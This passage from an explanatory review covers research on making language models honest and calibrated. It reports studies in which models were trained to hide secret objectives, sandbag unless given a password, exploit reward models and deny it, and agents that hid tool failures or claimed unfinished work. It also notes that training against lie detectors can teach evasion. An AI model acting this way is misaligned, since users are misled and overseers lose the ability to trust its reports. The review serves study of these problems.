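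This explanation fits Qwen without web pages less well. Under the two-valued reward, that model answered almost every CRAG question and was right only 35.3% of the time, so answering everything would have lost points under the three-valued reward. Yet the model trained with the three-valued reward learned to be selective, answering a third of the questions and getting about 74% of those right. This is possibly because it reasoned in writing about each question before refusing, so the decision may have depended less on a shared mechanism.

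When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the model they were training abstained on almost every question. It answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly. They attribute this to the checker's crude marking. Che's theory suggests how this could happen. A checker that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording lowers the expected reward for answering, which can make it lower than the reward for abstaining.

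Models may often lose more points from wrong answers than they gain from right ones on hard questions. When AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test with λ = 1, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

### Reporting confidence first and abstaining later

Che and colleagues' proposed fix is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, so it keeps receiving a learning signal. The developer hides answers with confidence below the threshold only when the model is in use.

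The reward is the same as Damani's, except that the bonus for a right answer is 2 instead of 1. With a bonus of 1, a model gains very little by improving on very hard questions. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to its average reward. With a bonus of 2, a model that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of p + p², where p is its chance of being right, so the same improvement adds 0.12.

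They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way on the same mix of questions. At the 82% threshold, it answered about 80% of easy questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run with the larger model reached 98% and 94%, respectively. However, the confidence came from a small network that read the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in the answer would work as well.

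Reporting confidence did much better than the penalty rule in these experiments, but the researchers had chosen the mix of questions to meet a condition for the collapse. Arora and colleagues found that training a model directly to abstain worked better than applying a cut-off to its stated confidence, which gives some reason to doubt the advantage of reporting confidence. However, they used Damani's smaller bonus, and the larger one might have done better.

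Applying a confidence threshold after training lets a developer require 50% confidence for trivia and 90% for medical questions without retraining. This works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate on the questions users ask, and Damani's model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

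## Can a model be trained to admit its own errors?

A confidence threshold stops only some wrong answers from reaching the user. Self-report training deals with the rest by teaching a model to admit, when asked, that it gave a wrong answer or broke an instruction.

### From quiz mistakes to secret objectives

Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The model learned to imitate both the first answer, right or wrong, and the honest reply that followed, so it also learned to make mistakes. On new questions it gave a false answer 39% of the time, but when asked whether an answer was true, it reported correctly 96% of the time.

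The researchers then tested whether this habit carried over to a very different situation. The model worked for a user on four tasks, most of them long and multi-step. In half of the runs, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) also included a second objective and an instruction to keep it secret. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

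They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's admissions that are true, and recall is the share of secrets that it admits. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose 20 of 40 conversations involve a secret. A model that admits 18 of the secrets and wrongly confesses in two other conversations has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9. A model that always denies having a secret has an F1 of 0, and one that always confesses has an F1 of 0.67.

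Before training, GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0. After training it scored 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. The wording of the question mattered, though. Li and colleagues tried two questions on each of four topics:

| Topic of the question | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Having a secret objective | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
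| Following the rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 |
| Causing harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 |

The scores on harm are lower than a model would get by always confessing, partly because some of the secret objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that RLHF has made models reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". If so, approval pressure affects which faults a model will admit, even after honesty training.

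The researchers then asked what the objective was. They had split each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interviews. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Starting with a multiple-choice question helped, because the model tended to build on its first honest reply. Adding a harmless cover story to the system prompt did not change the results on three of the four tasks.

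The model only had to report a secret objective that it could read in its own prompt. An objective that a model picked up during training might be harder to report, because the model may be unable to put it into words. The model also pursued its secret objectives as successfully after the training as before.

### Honesty or disobedience?

The model could also have revealed the secret because training made it less obedient, since the system prompt had ordered it to keep the secret. Li and colleagues checked this with 247 pairs of conflicting instructions unrelated to lying. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards.

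Training the model to give false answers caused this drop. When the researchers trained only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, the model stayed obedient but lost most of the new honesty. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the interviews recovered no details on any task. This is what one would expect if disobedience were producing the honesty.

Li and colleagues favour another explanation. A model that never makes these mistakes itself has little to learn from admitting them. When they trained a copy to give false answers without any admissions, its accuracy at judging those answers fell from 99% to 72%. Training on both the false answers and the admissions therefore has to overcome a tendency to misreport, which may produce a larger and more general change.

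Other experiments also suggest that the admissions matter. In one, the researchers reversed a random 10% of the admissions, and the transfer to secret objectives weakened.

In another experiment, they used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. They trained one copy to judge answers by the answer key and another to judge them by what GPT-4.1 evidently believed. Training on the answer key produced almost no transfer, but training on the model's beliefs produced a good deal. Both copies learned from the same first answers, so a general drop in obedience would not easily explain the difference.

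A model that repeats a wrong date from a bad encyclopaedia is being honest, and training it to reply "I was not telling the truth" teaches it to say something it doesn't believe. Developers who want to train honest admissions should therefore use questions to which the model knows the answer, even though corrections on hard questions might improve its accuracy more.

### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

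Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared a wide range of methods on Anthropic's Claude models. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead. Genuine mistakes don't count, so the study is about concealment and provides little evidence about ordinary errors.

The team used five settings, and in three of them it had trained the model to lie or hold back. The last column shows the results of the best combination of methods.

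| Setting | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Stated falsehoods that suited a role in its prompt | Near or above 80% honest |
| Suspicious user | Chose wrong answers when the user hinted at a harmful purpose | Near or above 80% honest |
| Coded instruction | Obeyed a coded instruction and denied knowing it | Near or above 80% honest |
| Password | Solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt held a password | 58% of the unlocked performance |
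| Hidden aim | Exploited known flaws in reward models and denied it | Least progress of the five |

The most successful training method was ordinary fine-tuning on honest replies. In the training conversations, the system prompt told the model to deceive users, for example by playing down a car's brake problems. In some, the user asked whether the model had deceptive goals, and it disclosed its instructions. In others, it had already given the bad advice and admitted this when asked. None of the data came from the five settings.

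This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on computer code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so disrupting the behaviour the team had trained in does not fully explain the gain.

The conversations in which the model disclosed its instructions did more, on their own, to make its answers honest than those in which it admitted earlier lies. The admissions, which resemble Li's data, did more to improve the model as a lie detector.

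More elaborate methods did worse than fine-tuning and prompting. Adding random noise to the model's internal activations helped only in the password setting. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with honesty had some effect, but less than fine-tuning. Probes trained to recognise false statements generalised poorly. The team also tried to give the model a separate honest persona, but the persona still lied at times. Wang and colleagues caution that some of these methods might work better with more development.

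Even the gain from fine-tuning is modest for someone who can check the replies. In four of the five settings, asking the original model four times with a good honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply more often than asking the fine-tuned model once. An auditor can follow up on four conflicting replies, but an ordinary user would not know which to believe.

### Models trained to suppress facts

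A model that researchers have trained to lie may differ from one whose dishonesty arose in normal development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse questions about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. The same models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently contain at least some of the facts.

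The team wrote 90 questions and matched them with more than 1,500 facts taken from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. Each fact had to appear in at least three of the model's 20 answers to a question and pass a check by a second model. This makes the facts fairly reliable, though they could contain errors that both models share.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous reply was fully honest and unbiased. The smaller model improved most. Over ten answers to each question, it revealed 26% of the facts about suppressed topics before fine-tuning and 73% after. The training data did not cover these topics, so the model must already have had this knowledge.

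Some of the gain may have little to do with honesty training. Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat conversations, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship. But when they had DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrite the Alpaca answers, the benefit disappeared. The original answers may therefore have passed on some openness from the Western model that wrote them.

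None of the methods removed all the falsehoods. The researchers also tested three much larger models, but only with prompting methods, because fine-tuning them would have been too demanding. The fine-tuning results therefore come only from the two smaller models.

### Asking a model about its own answer

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the original models to judge their own false answers. Both Qwen models did this almost as well as an uncensored model when the answer was presented as another model's work. They did worse when asked directly whether their last reply had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model gave more false confessions, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

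Wang and colleagues similarly found that their models could often identify their own lies when the researchers quoted the conversation back to them, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation worked less well than quoting the text.

A model can have the information to recognise a falsehood and still fail to report it when a user asks. It can also apologise for things it got right. When Wang and colleagues continued conversations in the password setting, the model conceded that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said that 40% of its correct ones were wrong. A user would find such admissions hard to interpret. Li guarded against false admissions by including as many right answers as wrong ones in the training data.

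Good self-judgement could also provide a training signal when there is no answer key, although a model might then learn to fool the detector.

### How far honesty carries over

Li's experiment is the most striking case of transfer, since short quizzes changed what a model said after long, unrelated tasks. But the effect shrank when the model admitted mistakes it had not learned to make, or when some of the admissions were false. The effect also weakened when a system prompt told the model to admit factual errors during training, and on two tasks the interviews then recovered no details. The model may have learned to follow that instruction instead of becoming more honest in general.

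The starting model also matters. Without self-report training, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details in Li's tasks, while GPT-4.1 revealed none. In Anthropic's study, the same honesty data worked well in some settings, but the model with the hidden aim remained mostly dishonest. Fine-tuning alone made that model honest 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting.

Dishonesty may not spread easily either. In informal experiments, researchers had an open model argue for its guess about the gender of a blog's author. They trained some copies on arguments for the right answer and others on arguments for the wrong one. On Casademunt's 90 questions, both kinds of training changed the model by about the same amount.

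The researchers then selected persuasive false arguments in cases where a probe could usually recover the right answer from the model's activations. Training on these made the model's answers to the political questions somewhat more dishonest but had no effect on its results on a test of lying under pressure. The researchers had only a few dozen such arguments, so a larger set might have had a larger effect.

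A wrong answer in the training data may teach the model only that wrong answer, without making it more willing to deceive. By the same reasoning, developers can't assume that truthful examples will make a model honest in general. The better evidence that honesty carries over to other situations comes from training on examples in which the model has something to conceal and discloses it. In all of these studies the honesty training came last, so they don't show whether later fine-tuning would erode it.

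### Admitting a fault and volunteering it

In the lighthouse example, a user who reads that electric light arrived in 1931 has no reason to ask whether the answer was true. A model that admits errors only when asked would leave that user misinformed. To volunteer the error, the model would have to notice it without a prompt and then tell a user who was satisfied with the answer.

Some of the experiments come closer than others to testing whether a model will correct a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. Casademunt's political questions and three of Anthropic's settings (the role, the suspicious user and the password) measured the model's first answer, before anyone questioned its honesty. Training on admissions and disclosures made those first answers more truthful, which is useful, but answering truthfully from the start is different from correcting a mistake.

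Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have more opportunities to volunteer a failure but often don't. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers? (2025)* reports on 11 widely used agents whose tasks ran into obstacles, such as a failed download. All of them sometimes withheld the failure or claimed to have done work they hadn't, although nobody had told them to deceive the user.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani compared agents' closing claims with what had happened in the software. On one set of tasks with everyday apps, agents designed to explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Some of these agents may have believed they had succeeded, and self-report training can't make a model admit an error it hasn't noticed.

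*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) suggests that missing information explains many of these cases. When a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named failure as a possible outcome reduced this rate about tenfold. When the tool's output made the failure explicit, the agents reported it honestly. Developers can therefore fix such cases by changing the prompt or the tool's output, without retraining the model. They can't do the same when a model misremembers a fact, such as the date of a lighthouse, because there is no tool error for the model to report.

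*Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes agents trained to flag their own deceptive behaviour without being asked. In transcripts Anthropic examined, one model disclosed an unauthorised change to its work only after direct questions, while several others disclosed theirs.

These experiments do not test whether a model will admit an error when doing so could lose the approval of the person it tells. Li's model had written instructions to keep a secret, and its training used no ratings. An assistant that volunteers an error does so in the answer that the user or annotator will judge. If raters who missed the error prefer the version without the admission, training on their choices would teach the model to leave such admissions out. A direct test would combine self-report training with a reward from such raters, then count how often the model corrects mistakes that nobody has pointed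 out.

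## Who scores the honesty, and can that score outweigh approval?

The experiments on rewards for calibrated confidence and for abstention left raters' approval out of the reward. Developers of general assistants can rarely do that, because many requests have no answer key, so they have to combine an honesty term with a score learned from raters. How honest the model becomes then depends on the sizes of the two terms and on where the honesty score comes from.

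### Adding approval to an honesty reward

The following sums are an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer subtracts a Brier penalty of weight w, while raters' liking for confidence adds a bonus of b·q, where q is the confidence the model states. For an answer with probability p of being right, these two terms are worth on average

b·q − w[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

A small increase in q brings a gain of b per unit and a loss of 2w(q − p) per unit. The two are equal at q = p + b/(2w), so that is the best report, or 100% if the formula gives more. With b = 0.2 and w = 1, a model does best by stating 60% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

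| Chance of being right | Best report, b = 0.2, w = 1 | Best report, b = 0.2, w = 4 | Best report, b = 1, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 32.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 70% | 80% | 72.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

Without the penalty, the model would do best by claiming 100% every time. The penalty reduces this overconfidence but doesn't remove it. In the second column, the model adds ten points to every answer with up to a 90% chance of being right, and a developer who knew the size of the bonus could subtract them. Above 90%, the model claims 100%, so the developer can't tell a 91% answer from a 99% one. Real raters may also like confidence more on some subjects than on others, in which case no single correction would work for all subjects.

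A heavier penalty reduces the exaggeration, but with b = 0.2 it takes a weight of 10 to bring it down to one point. The reward for a right answer would have to grow too, because if the Brier penalty outweighs it, a model can earn more by failing deliberately than by trying. Approval would then have little influence on these questions, even where it is useful, as when raters prefer clear answers.

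Approval also lowers the confidence threshold for answering. One scoring rule gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If raters' dislike of refusals adds a bonus g to every answer, right or wrong, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) + g on average. This beats abstaining when p is above (λ − g)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. With a bonus of 3 or more, the model does best by answering everything.

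A developer could restore the 75% threshold by raising the penalty to 7 or by giving abstentions the same bonus as answers. Both remedies require knowing g, but reward models' scores have no fixed unit. If answering outscored abstaining by 5.89 points, the margin by which plain openings outscored hedged ones in Zhou's test, the gap would far outweigh a penalty of 3.

Nahar's participants rated even false answers above refusals, so a model rewarded only for satisfaction would maximise its reward by answering every question, however uncertain the answer.

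### Where the honesty score can come from

These sums assume that the honesty term compares answers with the truth. Developers can get that score in several ways, most of which only approximate the truth.

| Source of the score | What it can grade | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Correctness, and so calibration and abstention, on questions with known answers | Open questions, and right answers in unexpected wording |
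| Human raters | Any answer, including advice and summaries | Errors they can't detect, and the effect of their own tastes |
| Reward model | Any answer, in the quantities that training needs | The same errors as the raters it learned from, sometimes enlarged |
| AI judge (a language model with instructions for marking answers) | Any answer, against written criteria or a reference answer | Errors it doesn't recognise, and the effect of tone on its verdict |
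| Lie detector | Whether a statement contradicts what the model seems to believe | Honest mistakes, and lies unlike those it was built on |

The answer key is the safest of these sources because a confident tone doesn't change the score. For questions without an answer key, researchers have tried to make the other sources less likely to favor confident-sounding answers.

### Repairing a reward model that likes high numbers

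An early attempt is *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the study in which reward models gave higher rewards to whichever copy of an answer had the higher confidence score. The researchers started with RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

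Favouring a high score is reasonable if the answer is good, but the reward models also favoured high scores on rejected answers. When the preferred answer ended with a low score and the rejected one with a high score, the models chose the rejected answer far more often than they did without scores, so the scores partly cancelled the difference in quality.

The reward models probably didn't learn this directly from raters, because ordinary comparison data seldom contain confidence scores. They may have learned to reward confident wording and generalized that to high confidence scores.

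A developer can also use a test like this to estimate b. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 1.2 when it states 90% confidence and 0.4 when it states 10%. The score rises by 0.8 as confidence rises by 0.8, so b is 1. A Brier penalty of weight 1 would then leave the trained model overstating its confidence by up to 50 percentage points.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. PPO-M, named after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation), fine-tunes the reward model on answers with scores attached. The loss for each pair is

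−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

It falls when the reward model gives preferred answers more credit for high confidence and rejected answers more credit for low confidence.

PPO-C keeps the same reward model but changes how training uses its score. The developer removes the stated confidence from the reply and scores the rest, which gives r. The final reward is r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and m is a running average of recent scores. If m is 1 and an answer scores 2, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 2.8 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If the answer scores 0, stating 90% lowers the reward to −0.8 and stating 10% raises it to 0.8.

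Neither correction needs an answer key, which makes both easy to add to ordinary RLHF. Without one, however, "good" still means "preferred by raters". In the lighthouse example, raters picked the false 1931 answer, so PPO-M would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

PPO-C's reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the reported confidence s, so the model maximizes it by reporting 100% for any answer that scores above the running average and 0% for any answer below it. That average mixes different prompts, but the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so an above-average score may reflect an easy prompt rather than a good answer.

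The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts and added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn ones. The table gives the expected calibration error for the Llama model when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Dataset | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
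| SciQ (science questions) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Both corrections produced lower calibration error than ordinary PPO on every dataset, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of PPO's. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed (8.00 for PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C). The researchers also added the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and report lower calibration error there too.

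The gains are smaller than they appear. Where the model was badly overconfident, it remained so. AUROC for the corrected models ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 on these datasets, so their confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. Most of the improvement seems to come from stating lower confidence in general.

The results also count against the paper's claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. In this table, ordinary PPO lowered calibration error on four of the six datasets, probably because the model's accuracy rose on all four.

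### Newer reward models still mark down hedges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found the bias two years later. In *One Bias After Another*, they tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. They compared plain answers with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one.

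The reward models did not follow this order. On average, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the hedge was added to the right answer. For the leading model, the drop was 27 points. On a broad test of academic subjects, it ranked a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time. When both copies of an answer were wrong, and doubt was therefore warranted, it ranked the hedged copy higher in at most 10% of cases on any dataset.

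Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. Before the reward model produced a score, they subtracted the part of its activations that lay along this direction. The penalty for hedging a right answer nearly disappeared, ranging from 1.8 points to −3.6 (a small advantage for the hedge). Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

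After the correction, the reward models still tended to score the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version when they could identify it as right, but mostly did the reverse when they couldn't. This is an improvement, but it makes the reward for hedging depend on which answers the reward model can identify as right. A model that can produce a right answer its reward model can't identify could get a higher reward by sounding unsure.

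The researchers also repeated a version of Leng's test, attaching "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. They measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model favoured and whether the model could identify the right answer. Subtracting the whole confidence direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For another, subtracting half of it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but subtracting all of it cut the correlation to 0.10. A developer would need questions with known answers to find how much to subtract.

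The same technique failed to correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with users. On questions they could otherwise answer, the models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Subtracting an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. In theory, Shapira's penalty avoids that trade-off, but only because the developer already knows which beliefs are false.

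### A correction can move the problem

Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewards they had corrected for hedging, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a model would express doubt more appropriately. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the leading reward model from the hedging tests, with an added penalty for length.

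The strongest length penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy dropped from 56% to 41% on trivia questions and held steady on multiple-choice questions. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already gave higher scores to answers without them.

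In the runs without a length penalty, the model's stated confidence, AUROC and trivia accuracy all stayed where they had been before training, even though its reward model heavily penalised hedges. One possible reason is that the training prompts, which were general requests, gave the model few occasions to state its confidence. Whatever the reason, a reward model's bias in scoring prepared answers doesn't necessarily carry over to the model trained with it.

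Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test of this kind, which scores a fixed set of answers, can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The side effects appear only in the new answers that the model writes after training. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend training on the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among many sampled answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

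### AI judges and hedged answers

A developer can ask a language model to grade the answers instead of using the reward model. The developer can instruct the language model to grade only for correctness, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. The researchers added hedges or emphatic phrases without changing the content, then gave five AI judges the question, a reference answer and the reworded reply. The table shows how two of the judges marked GPT-4's answers.

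| Judge | Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Emphatic | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Emphatic | 94.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | Hedged | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge treated a hedge almost as an admission of error. It caught more wrong answers when they contained hedges, but it also rejected half of the hedged answers that were right, even though it had been given the reference answer.

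Used as a training signal, this would teach a model to drop its hedges. Under Damani's reward, a model that correctly predicts its chance of acceptance receives the square of that chance. A right answer would receive 0.90 if worded plainly and 0.23 if hedged.

The larger judge was much less affected, and the researchers found the same pattern across the judges they tested. Even so, when they added hedges to a stronger model's answers, the judges switched to preferring a weaker model's answers in over 30% of cases.

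Human judges given the reworded answers were not biased in this way and judged them by correctness. Zhou's annotators chose hedged answers slightly less often, but they were picking the answer they preferred. Developers who use people to grade honesty may therefore get better results by asking whether an answer is correct than by asking which answer is better. This would help only where raters can tell whether an answer is correct, and Wen's evaluators still accepted many errors even though they were paid to spot them.

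The judges in that experiment are old by now. A more recent test, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), made one of two answers sound more confident and measured how far the verdict moved. With an ordinary judging procedure, the probability of the favoured verdict shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The shift was at most 2 points with the most resistant procedure and 8 to 14 with the most susceptible. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by changing the judging procedure while keeping the same model. However, AI judges may not flag their own doubtful verdicts, because *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right.

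A judge might notice a hedge and still give it the wrong weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated noticing from weighing by asking 21 AI judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as specificity, factual correctness and expressed uncertainty. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighed the attributes.

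This suggests that a developer could ask the judge about each attribute and decide separately how much a hedge should count. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute ratings fixed and fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised agreement with the labels for new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each dataset, the method beat fine-tuning on all four judges they compared.

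The labels are the weak point for honesty. Eleven of the 17 datasets had labels based on human or AI preferences, and weights fitted to such labels would reproduce any bias they contain against hedging. Reweighting also can't correct faulty ratings. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so honesty training would rely on an attribute that judges assess poorly.

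Rewarding caution creates the opposite problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a reward based on comparing the claims in different captions. A model can game the judge by hedging systematically, since a caption that calls a coat "red or orange" is harder to mark wrong than one that commits to a colour. To discourage this, *ClaimDiff-RL* multiplies the reward by e^(−c·n), where n is the number of ambiguous phrases beyond a free quota that grows with the length of the caption. If c were 0.1, five phrases over the quota would cut the reward by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt was justified, so a model describing a blurred photograph could lose reward for honest hedges.

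### Scoring what the reader comes to believe

Calibration scores usually grade a model's numerical confidence rather than the sentences most users read. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers, gets 35 right, and states all 50 as plain fact. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a reader who trusts its wording will be wrong 15 times. DeVilling offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the gap between confidence and wording is real for any method that trains only the number.

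In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues proposed training models to write text that lets readers make calibrated predictions, which they call linguistic calibration. During training, another language model plays the reader and answers related questions with probabilities. The training rewards text that leads to accurate probabilities, rather than scoring the confidence number the writing model gives.

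Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and a model can word it in three ways. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| Wording | Reader's belief in the claim | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 95% | 0.36 |
| "I think" | 80% | 0.28 |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 50% | 0.25 |

The last wording scores highest because it leaves the reader's belief closest to 60%. The reader may prefer the plain statement, but that preference doesn't affect the score. A rater who only had to report a belief could therefore help train honesty even if they preferred confident answers.

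Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. If f is a reader's belief, the average penalty over many readers is (mean of f − p)² + variance of f + p(1 − p). Suppose half of the readers take "probably" to mean 40% and half take it to mean 80%. The mean is 60%, which is right for this claim, but the variance adds 0.04 to the penalty. The reward is therefore higher for wording that everyone understands the same way, which may often be a number.

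Later work has focused on measuring what hedges convey. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a lexicon of hedging expressions and uses several language models to estimate how much confidence each one conveys, as a distribution instead of a single value. A language model then rewrites an answer using hedges that match the desired confidence, without changing the answer's meaning. Because this method adjusts the wording of an existing answer, the developer still needs a trustworthy confidence figure first.

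*MetaFaith* (2025) is about matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, which is close to honesty in the narrow sense. An AI judge rates how decisive the wording sounds. The researchers chose the judge by comparing several models and prompts with human ratings of 300 short hedged answers and 800 texts of various lengths, then keeping the combination that agreed best. Such a check matters whenever language models stand in for readers, because a model trained against a simulated reader could learn phrases that work on the simulation but not on people.

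Checking whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence doesn't require knowing the right answers, but a model can score well on this check while being confidently wrong. Scoring whether readers end up with accurate beliefs requires someone to decide whether each claim was true. If raters decide, the model will learn to leave readers believing whatever raters accept.

### Lie detectors as graders

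A lie detector would check whether the model believes its own statement rather than whether the statement is true. If it worked on any topic, it could grade honesty on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally to record the model's apparent belief, then asked it again under pressure, for instance by giving the model a role in which a lie would fit. They treated any answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviewed the candidates.

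They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to report whether they had lied in a given conversation. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. A detector trained on a model's false claims of being unable to do one task worked fairly well on similar claims about chess, but training on factual lies didn't carry over to role-play. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie.

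The labels may be part of the problem. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even the best ones. A model that gives in to a user may have had no firm belief to contradict, and a model playing a company spokesman may not represent its statements as lies.

Asking a larger model worked better, with Qwen3-235B reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using simple prompts. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether another AI had lied. Those figures come from conversations not optimised against the detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection, depending on how many lies the detector catches and how the training is done.

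## Do the gains survive a user's objection and later training?

A well-calibrated model can still abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Damani and colleagues measured calibration only on single questions, without user objections. Their model was less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so its calibration may also worsen after an objection, which its training didn't include.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

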